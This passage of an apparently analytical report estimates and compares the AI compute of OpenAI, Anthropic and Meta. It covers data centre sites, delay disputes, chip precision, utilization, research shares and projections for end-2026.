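Abilene's Blackwell chips give it more compute than New Carlisle on a fifth less power, but Abilene is a much less useful lower bound on OpenAI's total compute than New Carlisle is on Anthropic's. At the end of 2025, Abilene supplied only about a ninth of OpenAI's 1.9 GW, while New Carlisle supplied almost half of Anthropic's 1.4 GW. OpenAI's fleet was spread over many sites that it shared with other customers of its cloud providers.

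Oracle told investors on 10 September 2026 that it had delivered six of Abilene's eight buildings, or 618 MW. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates the last two to 1 November, because Building 8 looked about as finished in March as Building 3 had the previous September, and Epoch then thought Building 3 had opened roughly seven months after that. Epoch has since moved Building 3's opening to late May, so the same comparison would now put Building 8's in late November. OpenAI had planned to enlarge the campus but sent that capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took the neighbouring 900 MW site. None of the other six US sites in Stargate, OpenAI's building programme with Oracle and SoftBank, was running in April 2026.

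Prometheus, in New Albany, Ohio, consists of ordinary buildings, leased buildings and weatherproof tents, some with their own gas power plants. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* uses infrared drone video from 31 August 2026. In the video, the running turbines made up 69% of one plant's capacity, and four of the six tents supplied by that plant had warm roof vents. These two shares are roughly consistent, and Epoch put the whole site at 471 MW.

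The rise to 676 MW on 30 November is based on planning documents, not images. It depends on both gas plants being fully in service, and in early September the northern plant's turbines were installed but not yet running.

The estimate for Prometheus at the end of 2025 depends heavily on when its new capacity became ready. Epoch put the site at 76 MW based on an October 2025 image, and at 368 MW based on one from 18 January 2026. The difference is 332,000 H100e, a third of Epoch's median for all of MSL at year-end, and nobody outside Meta knows how much of it was ready by 31 December.

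Two buildings at Hyperion, in Louisiana, already had roofs in April 2026. Under the 150-day rule, they would have been operating by September, but the site's power stations were not due until December, and Meta has said the first phase will open later. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* puts that opening in January 2028, with 4.1 million H100e. Meta describes the finished cluster as 5 GW, but Epoch finds no concrete evidence of that capacity at this location.

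### What the count leaves out

Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's deployed AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30 to 79%. The database mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024 and misses many with less than 100 MW. Amazon's standard buildings, each of which can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, are also hard to assess from above. A lab's known sites therefore account for only part of its compute, and the shortfall differs between labs. For example, OpenAI would look far behind Anthropic at the end of 2025 if one compared only Abilene with New Carlisle.

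Photographs also don't show who is using the chips. Epoch lists two large Microsoft campuses, in Georgia and Wisconsin, as likely used by both OpenAI and Microsoft, but gives no split between the two companies. Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the coding company Cursor all use Colossus 2. Crediting each user with an entire shared site would count the same chips two or three times. New Carlisle's 818,000 H100e count towards both the compute Amazon owns and the compute Anthropic uses, so adding owners' totals to users' totals would also double-count chips.

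Comparing IT power with facility power also causes errors. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data centers near you* (2026) republishes Epoch's numbers with current IT power in one column and planned facility power in the next, and describes both as the power of the whole site. Its two figures for Abilene, 824 MW and 1,154 MW, cover the same eight buildings, but the table makes more than a quarter of the site's power appear to be still to come.

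### Were half of the 2026 openings late?

In the spring of 2026 many news outlets reported that about half of the US data centres due to open that year were delayed or cancelled. The figure came from the research firm Sightline Climate (2026), which tracks 777 data centres of more than 50 MW announced around the world since 2024. About 140 projects with at least 16 GW were due in 2026. Sightline found that only 5 GW of that was under construction and 11 GW had only been announced, although building usually takes 12 to 18 months. It predicted that 30 to 50% of the capacity due in 2026 would not open that year.

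This forecast covered delays worldwide, and Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) presented it that way in February. In April, Bloomberg reported on the US part of the data, about 12 GW. The headline of TechRadar's *If one piece of your supply chain is delayed* then described nearly half of US data centres as "canceled or delayed". TechSpot (2026) applied the worldwide forecast to the US.

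SemiAnalysis rejected the claim in June. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) wrote that their forecast for what the largest operators would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1% in six months. Their forecast for capacity that developers build and lease out had changed by less than 5%. They argued that Sightline had missed most of the real construction, since two companies alone were building more than 5 GW. They also thought many of the supposedly late projects had never been realistic prospects for completion in 2026. One developer, for example, had promised 300 MW for that year at a site where satellite images showed no work.

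The two firms used different samples. Sightline started from what developers had announced for 2026, and announcing a project requires little commitment. SemiAnalysis puts a project on its timeline only if land, power, permits and equipment orders suggest it is likely to happen. It moves speculative projects to 2028 or later, so half of the announced projects could slip without changing its forecast.

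Later satellite evidence supports SemiAnalysis on the amount of construction. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026) counted 58 GW under construction in the US in November. Developers had started 38 GW in the previous 12 months, so at least 20 GW had been under way for more than a year. Some of this capacity was never due in 2026, but it is hard to reconcile with only 5 GW of serious projects.

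SemiAnalysis's stable forecast doesn't show that data centres opened on time, because it could have been wrong all along and the year it covered was only half over. The firm also sells the model it was defending. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* reports that SynMax, which analyses satellite images, found signs of delay at about 40% of the sites it examined. SynMax expected projects for Microsoft and OpenAI to miss their dates by more than three months. The companies denied this, but in the autumn Microsoft cut its forecast of the year's capital spending by $5 billion because partners were delivering capacity late, according to ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026).

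### How late the labs' own sites were

Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026) reports that of 110 projects Sightline expected to open in 2025, 26% were late and another 10% quietly changed their target dates. (Sightline's own statement applies the 26% to capacity, not to projects.) Most of the late projects were pushed into 2026. A quarter to a third is a fair guide to how often announced dates slip, but it mixes the labs' main campuses with projects by inexperienced developers.

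Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) forecast the month in which each of several campuses would pass 1 GW of facility power. Comparing those forecasts with the current timelines allows a closer check. The timelines give IT power, which must be multiplied by the PUE that Epoch uses for each site to find when the campus passed 1 GW or is expected to.

| Site | Forecast in November 2025 | Present estimate | Difference |
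|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Anthropic) | January 2026 | March 2026 | 2 months |
| Abilene (OpenAI) | July 2026 | November 2026 | 4 months |
| Prometheus (Meta) | May 2026 | April 2027 | 11 months |

All three sites fell behind forecast, even though construction was well advanced and the forecasts looked only two to eight months ahead. Some of the shortfall may come from revised estimates of each building's power capacity. This clearly happened at Microsoft's campus in Georgia, which Epoch expected to reach about 1 GW in March 2026 and now estimates will have only 859 MW when complete. Three sites are too few to show that Meta builds more slowly than the others. But a delay of a few months is evidently normal for campuses like these, and that is enough to push an autumn opening past 31 December.

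Sites at an earlier stage can be delayed by years. Oracle said in June 2026 that it would start delivering OpenAI's New Mexico campus, planned at 2.2 GW of facility power, in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues expect the campus to get its first power in 2029, because it depends on a gas pipeline that state officials have refused to let cross public land.

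## How the ranking changes with the measure

The order of the three companies at the end of 2025, and the gaps between them, depend on the measure. The table shows the results for each measure. The compute figures come from Epoch AI's medians, and the averages for 2025 assume that each fleet grew at a constant rate during the year.

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 1.9 GW | 1.4 GW (OpenAI's estimate) | Unknown for MSL |
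| Owned compute | Almost none | Almost none | 2.31 million H100e |
| Owned compute in operation | Almost none | Almost none | 1.72 million H100e |
| Compute allocated to the lab | 1.74 million H100e | 1.19 million H100e | 1.00 million H100e (MSL) |
| Average allocated compute in 2025 | 0.90 million H100e | 0.56 million H100e | 0.54 million H100e (MSL) |
| Compute spending in 2025 | $16.3 billion | $7.33 billion | Unknown for MSL |
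| Share for research and training | About 50% | About 60% | Unknown for MSL |
| Research and training capacity | 0.87 million H100e | 0.72 to 0.79 million H100e | Unknown for MSL |

Anthropic and MSL had almost the same average compute over 2025. MSL started the year with slightly more than Anthropic but grew more slowly and had less by December. The December gap is therefore a poor measure of how much work each lab could do over the year.

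Meta's capex of $72 billion can't fill the gap in the spending row because capex buys chips and buildings that last for years, whereas a rental bill covers one year's use. Renting a fleet the size of MSL's would have cost about $11.7 billion a year at the $1.34 per H100e-hour that Epoch AI assumes for Meta's cloud contracts. That is close to Anthropic's spending rate in December, but it isn't independent evidence because it is only the H100e estimate converted into dollars.

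The two figures in that row don't cover quite the same costs either. Anthropic's figure includes data centre facilities, equipment leases and energy bills as well as cloud fees, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. OpenAI's reported figure covers only cloud compute.

### Where to draw the line around Meta

Meta ranks first by chips owned, with a third more H100e than OpenAI had available. If only running chips are counted, Meta's 1.72 million H100e is about level with OpenAI's 1.74 million. Including Meta's small rented fleet would put it slightly ahead, at 1.81 million. MSL alone has about 1.0 million and ranks third.

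The right boundary depends on the question. The running total shows how much compute Meta could turn to frontier AI if it gave up its other uses, but MSL's allocation is more relevant for forecasting Meta's next model.

MSL would have needed 64% of Meta's running chips to match Anthropic and 96% to match OpenAI. Epoch's interval for MSL's share is 33% to 81%. The table's order of Anthropic and MSL could therefore easily be reversed, but MSL could hardly have matched OpenAI unless Meta also had many more chips running than Epoch estimates.

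### Power against peak arithmetic

OpenAI's lead over Anthropic is a little larger in H100e than in gigawatts, because Trainium2, which used about half of Anthropic's power, does less arithmetic per watt than a Blackwell GPU.

The difference could reverse a ranking if fleets were less mixed. A lab with 1.5 GW of Trainium2 would have 1.13 million H100e, while a lab with 1 GW of GB200s would have 1.21 million. This problem will grow as labs add whole campuses of one chip type, because a comparison in gigawatts overstates the relative compute of the lab with less efficient chips.

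### Changing the precision

An AI chip can multiply numbers stored in 16, 8 or 4 bits. Numbers with fewer bits are less precise, but the chip can process more of them per second. H100e compares chips at 8 bits by convention, though labs also train in 16 bits and have begun to train in 4.

The table gives manufacturers' specifications for chips' peak speeds, in trillions of operations per second without sparsity, and for their memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its own memory.

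| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 1,979 | No faster mode | 3.35 TB/s |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 8 TB/s |
| Google TPU v5p | 459 | 918 (integers only) | No faster mode | 2.76 TB/s |
| Google TPU v7 | 2,307 | 4,614 | No faster mode | 7.37 TB/s |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 667 | 1,299 | No faster mode | 2.9 TB/s |

Moving from 8-bit to 16-bit numbers hardly changes the relative speeds of these chips, because each loses about half its speed. A GB200 equals 2.53 H100s at either precision, and a TPU v7 equals 2.33. Trainium2 goes from 0.66 to 0.67. The fleet totals would therefore barely change in 16-bit H100 equivalents.

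Sources disagree even about the speed of Nvidia's Blackwell. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) takes its 16-bit peak from Nvidia's specification for a rack of 72 GB200s, which works out to 2,500 teraflops per GPU. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) gives a speed for the same rack that implies 2,250 per GPU, the figure for the standalone version of the chip. Using the lower speed for all of OpenAI's Blackwells would cut its total by about 6%, to 1.63 million H100e.

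The 8-bit column also combines integer and floating-point formats. The TPU v7 is the first TPU with native support for 8-bit floating-point numbers, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). Older TPUs gain speed only from 8-bit integers, which need different training methods. *AXLearn* (2025), a paper on Apple's training software, includes settings that use 8-bit integers on an older TPU and 8-bit floating point on H100s. For a lab that couldn't train with integers, a TPU v5p would deliver only half its H100e rating. Anthropic hasn't disclosed which TPU generations it uses.

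Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips can both do ordinary 8-bit arithmetic, but only Blackwell handles the newer 8-bit format MXFP8 in hardware, as *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) explains. In MXFP8, every block of 32 numbers shares a scaling factor, which preserves more accuracy.

Measured at 4 bits, Anthropic's compute would drop from 68% of OpenAI's to between 42 and 57%. A GB200 is twice as fast at 4 bits as at 8, reaching the 10,000 trillion operations per second that *LatentMoE* (2026) uses in its calculations. The other chips in the table have to process 4-bit numbers at their 8-bit speed, so a GB200 becomes worth about 5 H100s. Blackwells supplied more than 60% of OpenAI's 8-bit capacity, so its fleet would count as about 2.8 million H100 equivalents. Anthropic's would count as between 1.2 million, if it had no Blackwells, and 1.6 million, if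 all its chips other than Trainium2 were the same Nvidia mix as OpenAI's.

In practice, labs don't get all of this gain. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a paper by Nvidia engineers, reports that each GB200 training DeepSeek-V3 with Nvidia's own software performed 857 trillion useful operations per second in 16-bit and 1,048 trillion in 8-bit. Output rose by only 22% even though the peak doubled, because the chips also spend time moving data and doing steps that need higher precision. Training in 4 bits needs still more preparation, such as scrambling the values before rounding them and rounding some of them up or down at random. The 8-bit count seems a reasonable choice for 2025, and the 4-bit count mainly shows how much OpenAI could gain if 4-bit training becomes routine.

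### Why memory speed matters for inference

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chips have to read the model's parameters, or weights, from memory, but they do only one multiplication and one addition with each weight. If a chip serves only a few users at once, most of its arithmetic units wait for data.

According to its specifications, a GB200 can do 10,000 trillion 4-bit operations and read 8 trillion bytes per second, or 1,250 operations for each byte read. Each byte holds two 4-bit weights, which need four operations per token. The chip therefore has to work on about 310 tokens at once (1,250 ÷ 4), one for each user, to keep its arithmetic units busy.

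The number is much higher for a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. *LatentMoE* gives the example of Qwen3-235B, which sends each token to 8 of its 128 experts, so about 5,000 tokens have to be in progress for each expert to receive 310. Larger batches can make users wait, and the chip must also read the stored context of each conversation. This is less of a problem in training, which processes a great many tokens together.

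Memory bandwidth can therefore be the better measure of how much text a fleet can generate. Trainium2 has 4.4 TB/s of bandwidth for each H100e of arithmetic, compared with 3.35 for the H100 and about 3.2 for the GB200 and the TPU v7. If Anthropic's other chips resembled OpenAI's, its fleet had 74% to 80% as much memory bandwidth as OpenAI's. The range depends on how many of the Hoppers were H200s, which have faster memory than H100s. OpenAI still ranks first, but its lead is smaller than in the 8-bit count.

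Training and inference may eventually run on different hardware. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* notes that Google's next TPU generation reportedly has separate chips for each. A single H100e total would then combine chips that a lab can't easily switch between training and inference.

### From peak speed to useful work

Delivered training compute is the number of operations that a fleet actually performs for training and research over a period:

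delivered training compute = peak FLOP/s × MFU × fraction of time running × share for training and research × seconds

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual formula for MFU. Training needs about six operations per parameter for every token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to improve it, plus a smaller number for the attention mechanism, which relates tokens to one another. MFU is this total multiplied by the tokens processed per second and divided by the chips' peak speed. For a mixture-of-experts model, only the parameters that each token uses count.

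*Deep Ignorance* (2025) cites a practical limit of 794.5 trillion operations per second for an H100 that only multiplies matrices, or 80% of its listed 16-bit peak. In training, chips also have to wait for each other. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide*, exchanging data among 64 GPUs takes 10 to 15% of the time, and splitting a model into four successive stages leaves chips idle for another 15 to 25%.

*AXLearn* is the most useful source for comparing chips because it reports training the same models with the same software on Nvidia, Google and Amazon hardware. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) and *TorchTPU* (2026) add measurements for newer chips. All values in the table are shares of the 16-bit peak. Dense models use all their parameters for every token.

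| Chip | Model type | MFU | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Dense | 40–56% | *AXLearn*, *Deep Ignorance* |
| H100 | Mixture of experts | 32% | Calculated from the Megatron Core paper |
| GB200 | Mixture of experts | 30–34% | Calculated from the Megatron Core paper |
| B200 | Mixture of experts | 19% | *AXLearn* |
| B300 | Mixture of experts | 18–21% | *Beam Model Technical Report* |
| TPU v5p | Dense | 66–68% | *AXLearn* |
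| TPU v5p | Mixture of experts | 32% | *AXLearn* |
| TPU v7 | Various | 29–36% | *TorchTPU* |
| Trainium2 | Dense | 24–25% | *AXLearn* |

For comparison, Meta reported 38 to 43% for its Llama 3.1 models, which it trained on H100s in 2024, according to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026). Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which do less arithmetic for the amount of data they move, so the lower values since then don't imply worse engineering.

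Taken at face value, the Trainium2 result would lower the estimate of Anthropic's compute. On the same 70-billion-parameter model, Apple's software processed about 890 tokens per second on each H100, 700 on each TPU v5p and 365 on each Trainium2. Trainium2 did 41% as much work as an H100, although it counts as 0.66 H100e. The TPU did 79% as much work as an H100 but counts as only 0.46 H100e.

But software matters about as much as the chip. On one set of H100s, *AXLearn* found MFUs from 30 to 55% for the same small model, depending on the training software. Anthropic has far more reason than Apple to tune its software to Trainium2, and has had more time to do so since the test. The actual MFUs of Anthropic, OpenAI and MSL are unknown. The comparison also leaves out AMD chips, which made up a fifth of Meta's capacity.

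MFU tends to fall as a job grows. In *AXLearn*'s tests on TPUs, it fell from 63% on 256 chips to 52% on 4,096 for one model, and from 41% on 8,192 chips to 38% on 32,768 for a larger one. But *TorchTPU* found almost no change from scaling a mixture-of-experts model up to a full pod of TPU v7s.

Failures also slow training. When hardware broke during an Apple training job on 32,768 TPUs, the job lost 21 minutes of progress, even with spare machines available. One such failure every six hours would waste about 6% of the time. The *Beam Model Technical Report* reports a steady MFU of 21%, but slow restarts reduced the average to 18%.

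Later stages of training use the chips much less efficiently. *EngGPT2* (2026), which describes an open language model, reports average utilization of 21% in the main phase of training and well below 10% in post-training. Post-training refines a model after it has learned from its main body of text. It often requires the model to write answers and then learn from them, so it also has the memory problem of inference. If half of a lab's research chips ran at 35% and half at 8%, they would do 39% less useful arithmetic than if all ran at 35%.

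#### Which peak the percentage refers to

An MFU can be interpreted only if the precision of the peak is known. In the Megatron Core test, the GB200's 1,048 trillion operations per second were 21% of its 8-bit peak and 42% of its 16-bit peak. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* divides its 4-bit training throughput by the 16-bit peak so that its percentages reflect training speed rather than how fully the 4-bit circuits are used.

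H100e totals count 8-bit operations, while most published MFUs refer to the 16-bit peak, so multiplying the two gives double the correct answer. A calculation that uses 16-bit MFUs should count each H100e as 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

### Research or customers

OpenAI split its compute evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, which leaves 0.87 million H100e of its year-end fleet for R&D. R&D had a larger share in 2024, according to Epoch AI, and by 2025 OpenAI was serving around a billion users.

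Anthropic devoted a larger share of its compute to research and training than OpenAI did. Tom's Hardware calculates from the prospectus that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, and that at least $5.93 billion (66%) of it went to training, research and internal use. Applying that share to Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025 gives 0.79 million H100e for those uses. By this estimate, Anthropic has 90% as much research and training capacity as OpenAI, though only 68% as much compute overall. The gap shrinks from about 550,000 H100e to about 80,000.

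This calculation combines a 2025 share for OpenAI with a 2026 share for Anthropic. For 2025, Epoch AI uses reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on inference, a 60% share for training. Using that share lowers Anthropic's capacity to 0.72 million H100e, or 82% of OpenAI's. The prospectus supports a similar share. Tom's Hardware calculates that the research share was at least 52% in the first half of 2025. If it rose steadily from 52% to 66% a year later, it would have been about 63% on 31 December 2025.

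Any of these shares closes most of the gap, but differences in accounting may explain part of this. Anthropic's figure includes its employees' own use of Claude, which OpenAI may classify differently. On the other hand, Tom's Hardware subtracts the full cost of serving customers and a generous allowance for free users, so the true research share could be higher than 66%. The result also depends on the size of Anthropic's fleet. If Anthropic had 1.1 million H100e, as its cloud bill suggests, its research capacity was between 0.66 and 0.73 million.

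MSL's rank is even less certain by this measure. It would have needed to use 88% of its compute for research and training to match OpenAI, and between 72% and 79% to match Anthropic. Neither share would be unreasonable for a lab that had not yet released its first Muse model, although it also had to run the assistant in Meta's apps. Without a published split, MSL could rank anywhere from first to third.

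### A worked example for 2025

The formula for delivered training compute gives rough totals for two of the labs. The calculation below uses the average fleet during 2025 and each lab's split for that year. It assumes that MFU was 35% of the 16-bit peak and that the chips ran 90% of the time.

| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Average fleet | 0.90 million H100e | 0.56 million H100e |
| Peak at 989 trillion FLOP/s each | 8.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s |
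| After 35% MFU | 3.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s |
| After 90% running time | 2.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s |
| Share for training and research | 50% | 60% |
| Total over 31.5 million seconds | 4.4 × 10²⁷ operations | 3.3 × 10²⁷ operations |

At this rate, OpenAI's research and training chips would have done the about 5.7 × 10²² operations used for *EngGPT2* in seven minutes if the job could have been spread across all of them at once, which was not possible.

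Anthropic delivers 75% as much training compute as OpenAI over the year, although its research capacity in December is 82 to 90% of OpenAI's. Anthropic's fleet grew faster from a smaller base, so it was further behind on average over the year than in December.

The absolute totals could easily be wrong by a factor of two, mostly because the 35% utilization figure is a guess. The ratio is more reliable as long as both labs use their chips equally well. If Trainium2 ran at 25% utilization and Anthropic's other chips at 35%, Anthropic's total would fall to about 2.9 × 10²⁷, or 65% of OpenAI's. Higher utilization on its TPUs could raise the total again.

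### A training run that didn't start

A lab's training can also lag behind its installed capacity because the lab decides to wait. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from its main body of data. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic wanted the time to improve security and alignment, and that the delay would last at least six weeks and could be extended if Anthropic wasn't satisfied by January.

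The decision removed no chips from Anthropic's fleet, so its peak H100e and power stay the same. Most of Anthropic's compute bill also stays the same, because the company owes its largest suppliers minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity.

If the large run slips into 2027, Anthropic's delivered training compute depends on how it uses the chips in the meantime. If it runs smaller experiments on them, the total for training and research hardly changes. But it could also use them to serve more customers. For example, if the run would have taken 30% of the fleet and those chips served customers for six weeks instead, the research share would drop from 66% to 36%, and delivered training compute would fall by 45% during that time.

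Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic's October prospectus had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month", and that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the run begin. A perfect count of Anthropic's chips on 31 December would not show whether they were training its next model.

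## Projecting each fleet to the end of the year

None of the three companies has reported its compute for 31 December 2026, and Epoch AI publishes no formal forecast for that date. Analysts project it by adding a year of growth to the estimates for the end of 2025. They can base that growth on past rates, company plans, signed contracts or construction sites, and the resulting projections often differ considerably.

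### Four ways to project

The quickest way to project a fleet is to assume that it keeps growing at its past rate. According to Epoch's median estimates, OpenAI's compute grew 3.7-fold in 2024 and 4.5-fold in 2025. If it grew at one of those rates again in 2026, it would go from 1.74 million H100e at the start of the year to 6.5 or 7.9 million at the end.

Projecting from 2025's growth rate works less well for Anthropic, because that rate depends on a shaky estimate for 2024. Anthropic's compute grew 5.7-fold in 2025 if it started from Epoch's median of 209,000 H100e, but the ends of Epoch's interval imply growth of 4.0-fold and 8.2-fold. Repeating the lowest and highest rates gives a range of 4.8 to 9.8 million H100e for the end of 2026.

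Past growth rates also can't continue if the industry can't make enough chips. Epoch AI expects the world's AI compute to roughly triple in 2026, as it did in 2025. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together had a fifth of the world's compute and quadrupled their compute every year while the world total tripled. Their share would double in about two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. That limit is still far off in 2026, but it makes extrapolating from past growth unreliable for 2029.

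A company's plans reflect things outsiders don't know, such as promised delivery dates. But companies often announce plans to impress investors, and the dates can be vague. OpenAI's April memo forecast capacity in the low double digits of gigawatts. Epoch AI takes this to mean 2027, while Quartz (2026) describes it as "within a year". If it means 12 GW at the end of 2027, growth at a constant rate from 1.9 GW would put OpenAI at 4.8 GW at the end of 2026. The same method gives only 3.3 GW if it uses the memo's target of 30 GW by 2030. Distant targets are therefore not much help in projecting capacity at the end of the year.

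Adding up contracts by start date works if they state when capacity arrives and the suppliers deliver on time. *TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457MW of AMD-powered AI capacity* (Dina, 2026) reports a contract from November 2026 whose first chips should start work in the first half of 2027 and the last in early 2028. The contract adds nothing to OpenAI's total for 2026 and an unknown part of the 457 MW to its total for mid-2027. Many contracts include even less detail about timing. *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026) estimates that Microsoft's $250 billion agreement with OpenAI from October 2025 covers about 7 GW. That is more than most forecasts of OpenAI's capacity from all its suppliers at the end of 2026.

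Adding up sites under construction relies on physical evidence but misses chips that a lab rents in shared buildings. FutureSearch's *How many gigawatts of total AI data center capacity will OpenAI have* (2026) started from Abilene and the other Stargate sites and projected about 2.2 GW for the end of 2027. OpenAI already had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. The method also depends on opening dates, which often slip. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects 5.1 million H100e at that campus in the last quarter of 2028, but Knuhtsen and colleagues don't expect it to have any power before 2029.

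### OpenAI: 5 to 7 million H100e

In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that some third parties expected OpenAI to have 5 to 6 GW by the end of the year. If they meant IT power, OpenAI would add 3.1 to 4.1 GW during 2026.

Most of the new chips are probably Nvidia Blackwells. A megawatt of GB200s provides 1,210 H100e. The newer GB300 does the same amount of 8-bit arithmetic but needs about 6% more power, so a megawatt provides about 1,140. A mix of the two should therefore provide between 1,150 and 1,210:

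Low: 1.74 million + 3,100 MW × 1,150 ≈ 5.3 million H100e

High: 1.74 million + 4,100 MW × 1,210 ≈ 6.7 million H100e

This is growth of 3.0-fold to 3.8-fold. Epoch AI expects fourfold growth, which would give 7.0 million H100e, because it assumes that power grows 2.5-fold to 3-fold and adds an allowance for better chips. But OpenAI had already started switching from Hoppers to Blackwells in 2025, so another year of Blackwells raises the fleet's average efficiency by only 16 to 22%. To reach 7.0 million H100e with 6 GW, the chips added in 2026 would have to provide about 1,280 H100e per megawatt, more than any Blackwell does. OpenAI would need either more power or many of Nvidia's next chips, Vera Rubin.

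OpenAI's plan to spend $50 billion in 2026 leads to a similar estimate. If its rate of spending triples over the year, it will reach about $82 billion a year by the end of December. Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos estimate that OpenAI pays Microsoft about $14 million a year per megawatt. $82 billion a year would pay for 5.9 GW at that price, or 4.9 GW if the average price has risen by 20%.

The range of 5.3 to 6.7 million H100e is too narrow because it assumes the forecasts are right and only the chip mix is unknown. If the 5 GW is facility power, OpenAI would have about 3.8 GW of IT power and 4 million H100e. If OpenAI beats the forecasts and reaches 7 GW, it would have nearly 8 million. A reasonable 90% interval is about 4 to 8 million, with a middle estimate of 6.0 million.

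### Anthropic: 3.5 or 5 gigawatts

Forecasts for Anthropic vary much more. Measured AI, a newsletter about AI construction, projected 5 GW for 2026, as cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. *Future in motion*, a November 2026 New York Times article by Muppidi and Huang, reports that Anthropic is expected to have more than 3.5 GW in 2026. Kim reported that OpenAI's April memo predicted 3 to 4 GW.

To convert these figures to H100e, an analyst has to guess which chips Anthropic added. Suppose 40% of the new power went to Trainium (half to Trainium2 and half to the more efficient Trainium3), 30% to TPUs, and 30% to the mix of Hoppers and Blackwells that Anthropic rents from SpaceX. The new capacity would then average about 980 H100e per megawatt, compared with 1,150 to 1,210 for OpenAI's additions. The table adds this capacity to the 1.19 million H100e Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

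| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Power | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's memo (April) | 3 to 4 GW | 2.8 to 3.7 million H100e |
| Third parties cited by Epoch AI (May) | 5 to 6 GW | 4.7 to 5.7 million H100e |
| Measured AI (October) | 5 GW | 4.7 million H100e |
| Muppidi and Huang (November) | More than 3.5 GW | More than 3.2 million H100e |

The estimates may differ partly because they define capacity differently. Parekh describes a campus in Louisiana that will draw 330 MW to deliver 245 MW of usable compute, a ratio of 1.35. Dividing Measured AI's 5 GW by 1.35 gives 3.7 GW, close to the New York Times figure. The forecasts for 2027 differ by about the same ratio. Measured AI projects 9.5 GW, while Muppidi and Huang report that Anthropic aims to double its 3.5 GW to 7 GW. But Measured AI's series starts at 1.4 GW for 2025, the same as OpenAI's figure, and it would be odd for the definitions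 to differ only in later years.

### What Anthropic has signed

Anthropic's contracts help to decide between 3.5 and 5 GW, but most of their value has to be set aside because it is due in later years. According to Mint, the final prospectus lists $900.9 billion of long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, some of which run for up to 20 years. About half the money is due by the end of 2030, and only about $70 billion, or 8%, is due within 12 months. Anthropic was spending at a rate of $39 billion a year in the third quarter, so its payments are growing quickly, but far less than the total suggests.

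News reports have given smaller totals for Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* used a confidential draft of the prospectus, which covered six partners and about a decade. About 80% of the $518 billion was payable whether or not Anthropic used the capacity. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cites an estimate of $807 billion that mixes firm commitments with potential spending. None of these totals measures chips in operation, so the rise from $518 billion to $900 billion does not show growth in compute.

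The table lists the main agreements by start date. The amounts come from Muppidi and Huang, and most of the dates come from CNA, Forkast, InterCapital and UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*.

| Agreement | Size | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Google cloud | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Amazon | $110 billion, up to 5 GW | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 to 2029 |
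| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 |
| Google TPUs supplied by Broadcom | About 3.5 GW | 2027 to 2031 |
| AMD chips | 2 GW | From the first half of 2027 |
| Lease of Broadcom equipment | $63 billion | From 2027 |
| Louisiana campus | 245 MW | From the second quarter of 2027 |

The last four can't add any capacity by December 2026. The other four have started, but their start dates don't show how much capacity arrives in the first months. Some of the later capacity doesn't have a location yet. Anthropic had contracted 15 GW by October 2026, but Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) could link only 5.9 to 9.6 GW of it to specific sites.

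Even a fully financed order arrives in stages. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a lease of more than 1 GW of TPUs, for which investors committed $34.5 billion. They release the money in about 16 installments as the racks arrive, and Epoch expects them to have paid about $24 billion by summer 2027. If they pay at an even pace from August 2026, about a third of the TPUs will be in place by the end of the year.

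Adding up what should be running by then gives a rough total:

| Source of capacity | IT power |
|---|---|
| Fleet at the end of 2025 | 1.4 GW |
| Amazon's target for new Trainium in 2026 | 1.0 GW |
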